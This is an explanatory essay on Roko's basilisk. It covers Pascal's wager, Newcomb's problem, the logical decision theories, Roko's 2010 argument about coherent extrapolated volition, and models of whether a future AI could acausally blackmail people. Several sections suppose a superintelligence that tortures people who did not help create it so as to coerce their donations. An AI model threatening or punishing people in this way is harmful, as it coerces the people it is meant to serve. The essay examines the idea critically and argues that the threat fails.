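# Roko's basilisk and Pascal's-wager reasoning about AI risk and AI timelines

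## What are Pascal's wager and Newcomb's problem?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. This AI punishes people who knew it might come to exist and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted the idea in July 2010 on Less Wrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Readers there broadly rejected it, according to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on AI safety, but it became widely known. People often compare it with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for living as a believer in God. They also make this comparison when someone urges precautions against dangerous AI because even a small chance of catastrophe is too large to ignore.

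The basilisk combines two older ideas from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. The first, from Pascal's wager, is that a large enough reward or punishment can outweigh a tiny probability. The second comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices, and is that your choice may be linked to what another agent does even though it has no causal effect on that agent.

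### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician, sketched his argument in notes published after his death as the *Pensées*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, he held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, that everyone must nevertheless bet one way or the other, and that belief is the better bet.

The modern version of the argument uses expected utility. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Taking the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, compared with 0 for declining it, so the bet is worth taking.

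Pascal's problem has two acts and two possible states of the world. Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be any finite numbers.

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The expected utilities are then:

- Wager for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞
- Wager against God: p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃ = some finite number

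The size of p makes no difference as long as it is above zero, because even a billionth of an infinite quantity is infinite. It also doesn't matter how much the believer gives up by living piously if there is no God, since f₁ is finite however low it is. Pascal began with even odds, at which it is sensible to stake one life for an even chance of winning three (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). He then saw that he did not need even odds if the prize was an eternity of happiness.

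Philosophers have attacked every assumption behind this result. One is that the table is complete and correct. It includes only one god, who rewards belief, and omits other possible gods who might punish it (the many-gods objection). It also contains an infinite utility, which standard decision theory rules out. Hájek and Jackson explain that the theory assumes that if you prefer C to B and B to A, some gamble between C and A is exactly as good to you as B. Suppose C is salvation, B is one dollar and A is nothing. If salvation has infinite value, you will prefer the gamble to the dollar whenever it offers any chance of salvation, and prefer the dollar when it offers none, so no gamble is exactly as good as the dollar.

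Pascal also assumes that a rational person gives God's existence some positive probability. A strict atheist may set p at exactly zero, which removes the infinite term, since zero times infinity is zero by the usual convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others may decline to assign any probability, because they think even one half would require evidence that nobody has.

The last assumption is that rational people maximise expected utility. Even if we grant all the assumptions, the argument has a problem. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinite, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright. So does buying a lottery ticket and resolving to wager if it wins. Hájek concludes that Pascal's premises do not single out wagering for God as the rational act. Defenders can repair the argument by adding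 a principle to those premises, such as the sensible one that among acts with infinite expected utility, one should choose the act most likely to bring the reward.

The wager does not need an infinite reward. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal has only finitely many readers, so there is a lowest positive probability that any of them gives to God's existence. A finite reward large enough to justify the wager at that probability also justifies it at every higher one.

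### The threshold for a precaution

The finite version leads to a rule for ordinary risks. Suppose a precaution costs c and is certain to avert a loss L, which would otherwise occur with probability p. Without the precaution the expected loss is p × L. With it, the cost is c. The precaution is worth taking when

p × L > c, which is the same as p > c/L.

The ratio c/L is the threshold probability.

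For example, a traveller can pay $60 for insurance that would cover a $30,000 hospital bill. Her threshold for buying it is a 60/30,000 chance of such a bill, or one in 500. If she thinks the chance is one in 200, her expected loss without the policy is $150, so she should buy it. If she thinks the chance is one in 1,000, her expected loss is $30, and on the money alone she should not buy it.

She may still have good reason to buy the policy. An insurer has to charge more than it expects to pay out, so many policies look like poor bets in dollars. But c and L stand for utility, and a bill that would make the traveller lose her home may hurt her far more than 500 times as much as losing $60. If she minds the large loss three times as much as its dollar amount suggests, her threshold falls to one in 1,500, so a chance of one in 1,000 is enough to justify buying.

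Many precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it. If a precaution lowers the probability of the loss from p to q, the test becomes (p − q) × L > c. For a smoke alarm that halves the chance of dying in a fire, p − q is half of p. The rule also assumes that c includes every downside of the precaution, including any chance that it causes some other disaster.

Pascal's wager is the extreme case of the same rule. As L grows while c stays the same, the threshold c/L shrinks towards zero, and with an infinite L every positive probability exceeds it. A very large finite L has nearly the same effect. This creates a puzzle philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates a decision.

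### Newcomb's problem

In all these calculations, the state of the world is independent of the agent's choice, just as the chance of rain is the same whether or not someone carries an umbrella. Newcomb's problem drops that condition. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that the physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle and that the philosopher Robert Nozick, who heard of it through a mutual friend, published an article on it in 1969.

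In Newcomb's problem, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. The predictor has already made its prediction and left. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left box B empty if it predicted that you would take both. You know all this. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), you also know that the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

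One answer comes from evidential decision theory (EDT), under which an agent judges an act by how good the news of having done it would be. Learning that you had taken only box B would be excellent news, because it would mean that the million was almost certainly there. The expected values are:

- Only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

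An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act only by what it causes. The agent's choice cannot change what is in box B, so the agent compares the acts once assuming the box holds the money and once assuming it is empty.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates this by imagining that box B has no back and that a friend of yours is standing behind it, unable to signal. She sees either a million dollars or an empty box, and nothing you do will change that.

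The two theories lead to different choices even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. If the predictor is right with probability a, the EDT agent takes one box whenever a × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000 + (1 − a) × $1,000,000, which is true when a is above 0.5005.

People disagree about the answer, often with great confidence. In 1974 the mathematics columnist Martin Gardner printed Nozick's report on the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Eighty-nine writers would take only box B and 37 would take both. Professional philosophers lean slightly toward taking both. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

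Those who take both boxes know that they will probably end up with $1,000. They reply that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and they point to cases in which it is foolish to choose an act because it would be good news. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time, while smoking itself does not cause cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, since abstaining will not remove the lesion. An EDT agent abstains, because learning that she smokes would be bad news about her arteries. Some defenders of EDT answer that an agent who knows herself well enough will avoid this mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that agents who smoke under these versions of EDT also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

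Unlike the lesion, the predictor responds to how an agent will choose. This difference would matter to a CDT agent who could precommit, which means binding herself beforehand to an act that she would have no reason to perform when the time came. Before the predictor makes its prediction, she would gladly bind herself to take one box, since doing so causes the predictor to fill it. She would see no point in binding herself not to smoke, since that would not change whether she has the lesion.

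### Playing against a copy of yourself

The prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty with no superhuman predictor. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither can see or influence the other's move. The Alignment Forum gives these payoffs, with your own winnings first:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10, $10 | $0, $15 |
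| You defect | $15, $0 | $1, $1 |

In another version of the game, a CDT agent plays against an exact copy of herself, who reasons exactly as she does. She assumes that her own move cannot change the copy's. If the copy cooperates, defecting pays her $15 instead of $10. If the copy defects, defecting pays her $1 instead of nothing. She defects, the copy reasons in the same way, and each leaves with $1. But two identical reasoners in identical positions will make the same move, so the only possible outcomes were $10 each and $1 each.

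In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the Prisoners' Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. A good way to predict what you will do is to watch a replica of you in a replica of your situation, and a like-minded fellow player is such a replica, though possibly a poor one. With the payoffs above, an EDT agent cooperates if she thinks the chance, a, that both players make the same move is above 62.5%, where 10a exceeds 15 − 14a. Lewis himself defended defection, even for players who are certain to decide alike. He argued that a player who defects always gets more than she would have got by cooperating, because her move has no effect on the other player's.

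Critics of CDT reject the "would have" in that argument. They argue that if you imagine yourself cooperating while your copy still defects, you are imagining one procedure giving two different answers to the same question. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone imagining that the sum came out differently should imagine both displays changing.

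This thought is the basis of the logical decision theories, which treat a choice as the output of a procedure that others may also run or predict. The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* states the principle as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." These theories include timeless decision theory (TDT), by Less Wrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky; updateless decision theory (UDT), by the cryptographer Wei Dai; and functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares.

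An agent who follows FDT cooperates with her copy because both run the same decision procedure, and her choice determines its output for both. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem because an accurate predictor must have modeled that procedure. She also smokes in the lesion case, where EDT fails, because the lesion computes nothing and is only statistically correlated with smoking.

### Acts and policies

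The logical theories also raise the question of whether an agent should evaluate acts or policies. She can take everything she has observed as given and choose the best act. Or she can choose the best policy, a rule that fixes in advance what she does in each situation she may meet, and then follow it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call the second method policy selection.

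The two methods usually agree, but they give different answers in a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take him to town if she expects him to pay her $1,000 on arrival, but she cannot make him pay. If he judges acts one at a time, he will have no reason to pay once he is in town, because he will already be safe. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert. An agent who selects policies will pay, because a policy of paying if rescued saves his life for $1,000, so the driver gives him the ride.

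Such an agent doesn't need to precommit, because she already behaves as she would have bound herself to behave if given the chance. As a result, she sometimes does things that look pointless at the time, such as paying for a rescue that has already happened. Soares and Fallenstein identify policy selection as one of the two ideas behind UDT, which Dai (2009) proposed on Less Wrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The other is the idea from the copy case, that an agent chooses for every instance of her procedure at once.

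These theories remain a minority position. Soares and Fallenstein describe CDT as the academic standard, and they concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output from the one it actually gives. According to the Alignment Forum, TDT supports cooperation only when both players follow it and each knows that the other follows it and knows the same in return. They can then cooperate without any contact, even across great distances in space or time.

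## What did Roko argue in 2010?

Roko used these ideas about cooperation without contact to criticise a particular plan for a benevolent superintelligence. He was a prolific and respected contributor to Less Wrong. In the summer of 2010 he was an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). SIAI, the organisation behind the site, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some of the site's readers gave SIAI as much money as they could, hoping to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or suffers some other permanent catastrophe.

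On 22 July Roko published a post called "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden". According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a critical account that quotes him at length, the post was about the guilt of altruists who give everything to the cause and neglect the people they love. He mentioned an important figure in the movement whose partner was pressing for less involvement. The next day he posted a sequel, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which contained the argument now called Roko's basilisk. Yudkowsky deleted the sequel within four hours, and most people since then know the argument only from retellings.

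### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI in Roko's argument is the one that SIAI hoped to build. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. For example, a patient might ask for a drug without knowing that she is allergic to it. A doctor who cares about what she really wants will refuse, because she would not ask for it if she knew. An AI that follows CEV would treat humanity's wishes in a similar way.

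This proposal is attractive because the designers would not have to solve ethics first and would not lock in the moral opinions of their own time, which later generations might find appalling. Yudkowsky soon called the proposal obsolete, but people on Less Wrong were still discussing it as a plan in 2010.

Roko drew two consequences from it. The first was that an AI that cares about everyone has a reason to regret every day before its creation, since about 150,000 people die each day and it might have saved many of them. The second was that an AI that serves humanity as a whole might be willing to harm a few people to benefit the rest. The second is much more controversial, because most people object to torture, and an AI that extrapolates their wishes would presumably take that objection into account.

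### The argument step by step

Roko compressed most of his reasoning into one paragraph and added to it in the comments. In order, the steps are:

1. A benevolent superintelligence would want to exist as soon as possible, because people suffer and die while they wait for it.
2. Money that people give now to reduce existential risk makes it likelier that such an AI will arrive.
3. People who know about existential risk would give more if they expected the AI to punish them for holding back.
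4. An AI that reasons acausally, as agents do under the logical decision theories, could give them grounds to expect this. It could have precommitted to punish them even though their chance to help would by then have passed.
5. An AI that follows CEV would judge that the benefit of the extra donations outweighs the suffering of the people it punishes.
6. Such an AI might therefore punish everyone who knew about existential risk and gave less than 100% of their disposable income.
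7. People who had thought about this argument would be the likeliest targets, because they would have the best chance of working out what the AI would do.

Step 4 depends on a strange kind of threat, which the next section examines. The other steps are ordinary claims about incentives and values. Suppose that fear of punishment made the AI arrive one day earlier, and that the AI could have prevented all of that day's deaths. The threat would then save about 150,000 lives, but the AI would torment perhaps a few thousand donors. Someone who only adds up benefits and harms might accept that trade-off. Roko called it unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

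In Roko's scenario, the AI would punish some of the people who had tried to bring about the good future it created, and he suggested that the least generous half of them might suffer. Those who had never heard of existential risk, or who had ignored it, would enjoy that future. The AI would spare them because the threat is meant to make people give more, and someone who has never considered the AI cannot give more out of fear of it.

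It also means that worrying makes a person's position worse. Roko observed that a donor might give more to escape punishment, but that the AI has even more reason to threaten anyone who thinks this way. He reported that one person at SIAI had already had terrible nightmares about the possibility.

Roko wrote tentatively, of an "ominous possibility" and of what an AI based on CEV "might do". His argument does not depend on certainty, because a serious chance that a design would torture its supporters is already a reason to look for a different design.

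### The quantum billionaire trick

The trick in the title was a cheap way for donors to protect themselves. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every physically possible outcome of an event happens in some branch of reality. Someone who buys a lottery ticket will therefore win in some branch. If she has committed to giving any winnings to AI research, a version of her will make a very large donation. Roko proposed that this would fulfil her side of the bargain with the AI. When a commenter asked whether he was doing this himself, he answered "sure".

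Even if we accept the physics, an AI that cares about how much money reaches the research would have little reason to spare someone for buying a lottery ticket instead of donating. Suppose a $2 ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning $10 million. The buyer wins in one ten-millionth of the branches, so the average donation across all branches is $1. She would have done more for the research by sending it the $2.

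### What Roko concluded

Roko wanted SIAI to replace CEV with a goal that would not let an AI threaten people who were working to reduce existential risk. He did not conclude that everyone should donate. When a reader objected in the comments that threats of torture would lead people to storm SIAI's gates with pitchforks rather than send it money, Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks."

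Most retellings reverse this. According to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, Roko asked what we should do if we are certain that AI will become self-aware and all-powerful. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer decides to work on an AI because he thinks its rise is inevitable and it will punish those who did not help. RationalWiki presents the basilisk as a reason to accept certain ideas about the future of AI or to fund them, although it reports that Roko was partly trying to expose a flaw in CEV.

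| | Roko's argument | The popular version |
|---|---|---|
| What is the AI like? | Benevolent, with CEV as its goal | All-powerful, with no particular goal |
| Can people avoid creating it? | Yes, by choosing another design | No, someone will build it |
| Whom does it punish? | People who knew about existential risk and gave less than they could | People who knew about the AI and did not help create it |
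| What should people do? | Refuse to build it | Help to build it |

Rob Bensinger, a Less Wrong contributor, tried to correct the popular version in October 2015, after the site had lifted its ban on the topic. He attributed the mistake to confusing a conditional statement with an argument that uses it. Accepting "If P, then Q" does not commit anyone to accepting Q, and a person who finds Q unacceptable can use the same statement as a reason to reject P. For example, two people may agree that taking a certain job would mean moving to Alaska, but one may take the job and move while the other turns it down to avoid moving.

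Roko's argument and the popular version of it both claim that an AI that follows CEV and reasons acausally would punish people who knew and held back. In the popular version, we will build such an AI anyway, so the sensible course is to avoid being one of its victims. Roko thought that people could still prevent it from being built, and that the threat of punishment was a good reason to do so.

This is a practical conclusion about what to build. Q would be terrible, but that does not show that P will not happen or that utilitarianism is false. A moral theory could be correct even though some people would suffer if a powerful machine acted on it.

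Bensinger also complained that writers described the basilisk as an argument for extracting donations without giving an example of anyone who had used it that way. He thought this mattered because extorting money with a bad argument is much worse than owning a blog where someone else once posted one. His correction is right about Roko's conclusion, but the popular version has some basis in what Roko wrote. Roko discussed giving more as a possible response to the threat, and the lottery trick was a way of placating the AI. Roko seems to have advised frightened donors differently from the people who would choose the AI's goal.

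Roko's decision to publish the argument is also strange, because posting it on a popular website would endanger readers if the AI singled out people who had thought about the threat. Bensinger suggested that Roko may not have taken his own reasoning very seriously. Another Less Wrong user replied that Roko was badly frightened and needed other people's help to stop anyone from building such an AI.

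Roko's broader worry was that an AI could follow CEV exactly as its designers intended and still do something horrible, and that worry has come up again since. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats the suffering that could result from successfully giving an AI a bad goal as a serious and neglected danger. It includes a possible restriction on which wishes count. The AI would count a wish about a person called Steve only if the wish expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI counting it.

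That rule would stop the AI from hurting Steve to satisfy other people's wish that he suffer. It might not stop the AI in Roko's argument, which punishes donors to save lives, not because anyone wishes them harm. Roko's own proposal addresses that case directly by ruling out threats against these donors.

### Which objections apply to which version

Both versions fail if an AI would have no reason to carry out its threat once it existed. Other objections work against only one of them.

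Yudkowsky thought it obvious that an AI following CEV would never torture people for failing to help create it, since torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values. If he is right, step 5 is false and Roko has no case against CEV. The popular version is less vulnerable to this objection, because its AI need not be good. But a cruel or indifferent AI would lack the motive Roko described, which was to save lives by arriving sooner, so defenders of the popular version have to supply another motive. Yudkowsky added that if he expected some design to behave this way, "I would just build a different AI instead", so he and Roko agreed on what to do if Roko's prediction about CEV were true.

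The many-gods objection has more force against the popular version. Someone who helps one imaginary AI out of fear may anger another that punishes people for helping. Yudkowsky noted in the original discussion that one could postulate an opposing AI just as reasonably. The objection applies less to Roko's argument against CEV, because real people were considering the goal he discussed. If they had succeeded in building an AI with that goal, it would have been the one that existed. The objection does count against the lottery trick, since a ticket that pleases one AI might displease another.

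How much the improbability of the whole story matters also depends on what a person must give up as a precaution. In the popular version, the precaution may cost her all of her spare income for life. For someone choosing an AI's goal, the loss c is how much worse the alternative goal is than CEV. If another goal is just as good, c is close to zero, and even a small chance of torture is enough to justify the switch. If CEV is much better than the alternatives, abandoning it could do more harm than it prevents.

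Roko was willing to rely on tiny probabilities. When a commenter thought that even one in a billion was too high for the AI he described, Roko asked why the probability should be so low. He then argued that such a low probability would not matter, because 10⁵⁰ future lives were at stake and reducing existential risk by even one percentage point would bring such a large gain. One percent of 10⁵⁰ is 10⁴⁸, and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving that many lives has an expected value of 10³⁹ lives. Pascal's mugging uses the same reasoning, so anyone who distrusts it in that case should also distrust it in Roko's argument.

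The science-fiction writer Charles Stross also objected that people alive today will have only a remote influence on a superintelligence if it emerges from a simpler AI that repeatedly improves itself. According to RationalWiki, he compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do. This objection is more effective against step 2 of Roko's argument, because the less a donation affects when the AI arrives, the less the AI gains by threatening the donor. As a complaint about fairness, it doesn't weaken the argument, since Roko had already said that the punishment would be unjust.

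### Roko's later comments

Roko deleted his posts and left Less Wrong after Yudkowsky's rebuke. He came back briefly in December 2010 and wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas". He still put the probability of harm at about 1 in 500, which he did not consider very small.

Roko had apparently changed his mind by 2020, when, according to RationalWiki, he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and argued that the many-gods objection defeats both. The objection is a reason not to obey the basilisk, but he had never recommended obeying it as a general policy. His original question about CEV remains open, because whether a particular goal would lead an AI to punish people does not depend on what other imaginable AIs would do.

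## How could an AI that does not yet exist threaten anyone now?

The AI in Roko's argument could influence people who live before it only through what they work out about it in advance. It cannot send them a threat and then act on their answer, as a kidnapper can with a ransom note. By the time it exists, they have already helped to create it or failed to help.

### Alice and Bob

Less Wrong's wiki page *Roko's basilisk* explains how this might work with two agents. Alice lives first. Bob lives later and would like her to leave him a large sum of money. Alice is certain that Bob will exist, and she knows what he will do in any situation because she has his source code, the program that determines all his decisions.

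Suppose Alice has planted a wood that she hopes will outlive her, and Bob could cut it down after her death. Alice would lose 10 units of utility by leaving Bob money and 50 if the wood were cut down. Bob would gain 100 from the money and lose 1 by cutting down the trees.

If Bob follows CDT, he takes Alice's decision as settled and compares his options:

| Bob's payoff | Alice left the money | Alice left nothing |
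|---|---|---|
| Bob spares the wood | 100 | 0 |
| Bob cuts it down | 99 | −1 |

Bob does better by 1 in either column if he spares the wood. Alice can see from the code that Bob will reason this way, so she keeps her money. Bob might wish he had bound himself to take revenge, but he did not exist when that would have helped.

Now suppose both agents follow a logical decision theory. Alice predicts Bob by working through his program, so she has, in effect, a copy of it in her head. Bob treats his choice as also determining what that copy does. If the program spares the wood whatever Alice does, she foresees this and leaves nothing, so Bob gets 0. If it cuts down the wood when she leaves nothing, she foresees that too and pays 10 to avoid losing 50, so Bob gets 100. He therefore follows the second policy, and because Alice pays, he never has to cut down the wood.

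Alice acts on the code she has, and Bob later acts on the same code, so nothing travels back in time. The story assumes that Alice gives in whenever that would harm her less than refusing, but an agent with a policy of refusing blackmail would not give in.

Bob's decision theory matters more here than Alice's. Her bequest has an ordinary causal effect on what Bob does later, so a CDT agent in her place would also pay after reading the code. In this model, a person could reject the theories behind the basilisk and still have reason to fear an agent who followed one of them. The journalist David Auerbach, by contrast, wrote in 2014 that the basilisk was no threat to people who did not accept those theories.

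Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted" to punish people. The word "precommitted" is misleading, because the AI could not have bound itself before it existed. According to *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a post on Freethought Blogs, TDT lets an agent make the commitment after the other party has made its prediction. Bob has a policy that Alice can discover.

### What the AI gains from punishing people

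Nobody has the source code of a future superintelligence, so a more realistic model needs probabilities. Let a be the chance that a person complies if the AI's policy is to punish refusers, and b the chance that she complies if its policy is not to. Let g be the AI's gain from her compliance and k the cost of punishing her. The expected values of the two policies are:

- Punish refusers: ag − (1 − a)k
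- Punish nobody: bg

The punishing policy is therefore worth (a − b)g − (1 − a)k more than the other. The first term is the extra help the policy brings in, and the second is the loss from punishing people who refuse anyway. Alice's case is ideal for a blackmailer, with a = 1 and b = 0. Bob gains the full 100 and never has to punish anyone.

The table shows some less extreme cases, all with g = 100.

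| a | b | k | Value of the punishing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | +19.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 50 | −5 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | −10.8 |

In the first row, the policy makes people much more likely to comply, and the AI's gain easily exceeds what it loses by punishing. In the second, the policy doesn't change what people do, so the AI only loses the resources it uses for punishment. The third row might describe a benevolent AI, which would count the victim's suffering among its losses. In the fourth, the policy makes people less willing to help, as it would if the threat turned them against the AI.

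When punishment takes few resources, the AI can gain from the policy even if it wins over only a few more people. With b = 0.3 and k = 1, the AI gains once a rises above about 0.307, so the policy has to win over only about seven more people in a thousand. A superintelligence might be able to punish people with far fewer resources, and it would then need to win over even fewer. If a and b are equal, the AI loses no matter how few resources punishment takes.

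The basilisk story can raise donations without making a larger than b. Suppose that 10% of people would donate to AI research if they had never heard of the basilisk, and that 30% donate after reading about it. Roko wrote the story in 2010 with no superintelligence to consult, so his readers donate at the same rate whether or not the AI eventually punishes people. Both a and b are therefore 0.3, and the AI gets the 20-point increase in donations even if it never punishes anyone.

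For a to exceed b, people's beliefs about the AI must depend on its actual policy. Suppose 50% of people who expect punishment comply, compared with 30% of those who don't, and people guess the AI's policy correctly with probability r, whichever policy it has. If r is 1, then a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, as in the first row of the table. If r is 0.5, both are 0.4, and the punishing policy loses 0.6. It breaks even at about r = 0.515.

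So people would only have to predict the AI slightly better than a coin toss, as in Newcomb's problem, but they would have to do so whether or not the AI punishes people. Someone who always expects punishment is right every time if the AI punishes people and wrong every time if it doesn't. Her average accuracy is 50%, and the AI's real policy doesn't affect what she does.

### Why would the AI bother?

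Yudkowsky explained on Reddit in 2014 why he thought the basilisk would not work. He said the most blatant obstacle was that the AI would have no incentive to follow through on its threat. Once the AI exists, each person has already complied or refused, and nothing it does will change that. Punishing a refuser would therefore make the AI lose k without affecting whether it gained g.

This is CDT-Bob's reasoning, and Yudkowsky did not think it settled the matter. Anyone who accepts TDT's argument for cooperating with a copy has to consider whether a similar link between choices could give the AI a reason to punish.

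A commenter on the Less Wrong wiki's discussion page suggested in 2019 that the AI might punish people to establish credibility. This would be an ordinary causal reason, like a new government prosecuting its old enemies to warn its current ones. But it would apply only if the AI still needed people's help, and a superintelligence might not. Even if it did, it could threaten those people directly. The threat in Roko's argument was meant to make the AI arrive sooner, and punishing people for what they did before it existed would not do that.

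### Why not bluff?

Yudkowsky's next objection is that the AI would do best if people expected to be punished and the AI then did not bother to punish them. He compared this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which a selfish player does best by convincing the other player that she will cooperate in return, and then defecting. The AI would defect by punishing no one.

The numbers from the first row of the table show the temptation. Suppose that half of all people comply because they expect punishment.

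| The AI's policy | What people expect | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Punish refusers | Punishment | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5 |
| Punish nobody | Punishment | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| Punish nobody | No punishment | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |

The AI does 19.5 better with a real threat than with no threat, and another 0.5 better with a successful bluff. It therefore has a reason to punish people only if they would have seen through the bluff.

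If Bob's program pretended to be vindictive but spared the wood in the end, Alice would find the line of code that spared it. A person without the AI's code cannot check whether it would carry out its threat, so she has to ask what it would gain by doing so. If she concludes that it would gain nothing, she should not expect it to punish her, and the threat should not influence her.

### Could anyone know enough to be blackmailed?

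The bluffing objection therefore depends on how much people can know about the AI. Yudkowsky thought that "literally nobody on Earth", himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. Alice knows that Bob will exist, what he values, how he makes decisions and that he will keep his threat, but in 2010 nobody knew any of these things about a future superintelligence.

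The AI's superior intelligence does not solve this problem, because the frightened human has to act first, on a guess about what the AI will do later. This puts her in the position of the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who must foresee the player's choice before deciding whether to fill the box. The AI is the player, although people often give that role to the human. Even if the AI understood every human perfectly, it would gain nothing from a real threat if no human could understand the AI.

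A defender of the basilisk might reply that most of a superintelligence's mind would have no bearing on whether it punished people, so Alice would need to understand only the part of Bob's that did. *acausal normalcy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers some support for this. It argues that two distant agents could reach an acausal bargain with much less computation by writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other than by simulating each other.

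A programmer can prove that a sorting program will always put the largest number last without running it on every possible list. But to prove anything about the program, she needs the program itself or an exact specification. People reasoning about a future AI have neither, so they can argue only about what a rational AI would do. That helps only if they are right about what is rational and the AI turns out to be rational in that sense. The bluffing objection is a reason to doubt that such an AI would carry out the punishment.

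Defenders can also point out that a very weak link would be enough, since the break-even accuracy was only 51.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined two calculators both working out 6288 + 1048, and a person attempting the same sum can illustrate a weak link. If she rounds the numbers and guesses "about 7,000", her answer is inexact but still linked to the sum, because she would have guessed differently for 2288 + 1048. There would be no link if she wrote down 7,336 only because it was her lucky number, even though that answer is correct.

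People who fear the basilisk could be estimating what the AI would do or only guessing. If the reasoning in Roko's post roughly matches the reasoning that would determine the AI's behavior, then readers who follow it are making an estimate, and their conclusions are weakly linked to the AI's policy. If the AI's decision would depend on things that no reader has considered, they are only guessing. Guessing seems to me much more likely for readers who know nothing about the AI's design.

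In his angry reply to Roko in 2010, Yudkowsky warned readers not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only that could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through on the blackmail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail. In the calculation, detailed and accurate thinking would make a differ from b, but ordinary worry would not. In 2014 he asked why anyone would put so much effort into giving a blackmailer an incentive to hurt them.

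### The updateless reply

A more sophisticated answer to the objection that punishment comes too late relies on an updateless agent, which chooses its policy as if it had not yet observed anything, including its own existence. An AI that reasoned this way would treat it as uncertain whether people will build it. A policy of punishing those who refuse might then be worth having if it made people more likely to build the AI.

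Suppose that existing is worth 1,000 units of utility to the AI and that punishing refusers would reduce its utility by 5. Suppose also that people will build it with probability 0.31 if it has a policy of punishing them and 0.30 if it does not.

| | Judged after the AI exists | Judged as if before it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Punish refusers | 995 | 0.31 × 995 = 308.45 |
| Punish nobody | 1,000 | 0.30 × 1,000 = 300 |

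An AI that takes its existence for granted punishes no one and saves the 5 units that punishment would use up. An updateless AI punishes the people who didn't help build it, because it counts the possible worlds in which a more lenient policy would have kept it from being built. The hitchhiker who pays his driver after reaching town reasons the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT has the AI consider worlds it can see are not real, though this may seem perverse. Their agent takes the act that goes with the best hypothetical, even if in that hypothetical she would never have seen what she sees now. Soares and Fallenstein suggest understanding this as the agent acting as if she cannot tell whether she is really in the situation or only part of someone's prediction of it. Bob, about to spare the wood, might consider that he could be part of Alice's prediction. If he is, sparing the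 wood will lead her to keep her money.

This reply answers the complaint about timing but does not show that human behaviour depends on the AI's policy. The example assumed this by setting the two probabilities at 0.31 and 0.30. If both are 0.30, the punishing policy is worth 298.5 and the lenient one 300, so even an updateless AI spares everyone. The bluffing and missing-knowledge objections are reasons to think the two probabilities are equal.

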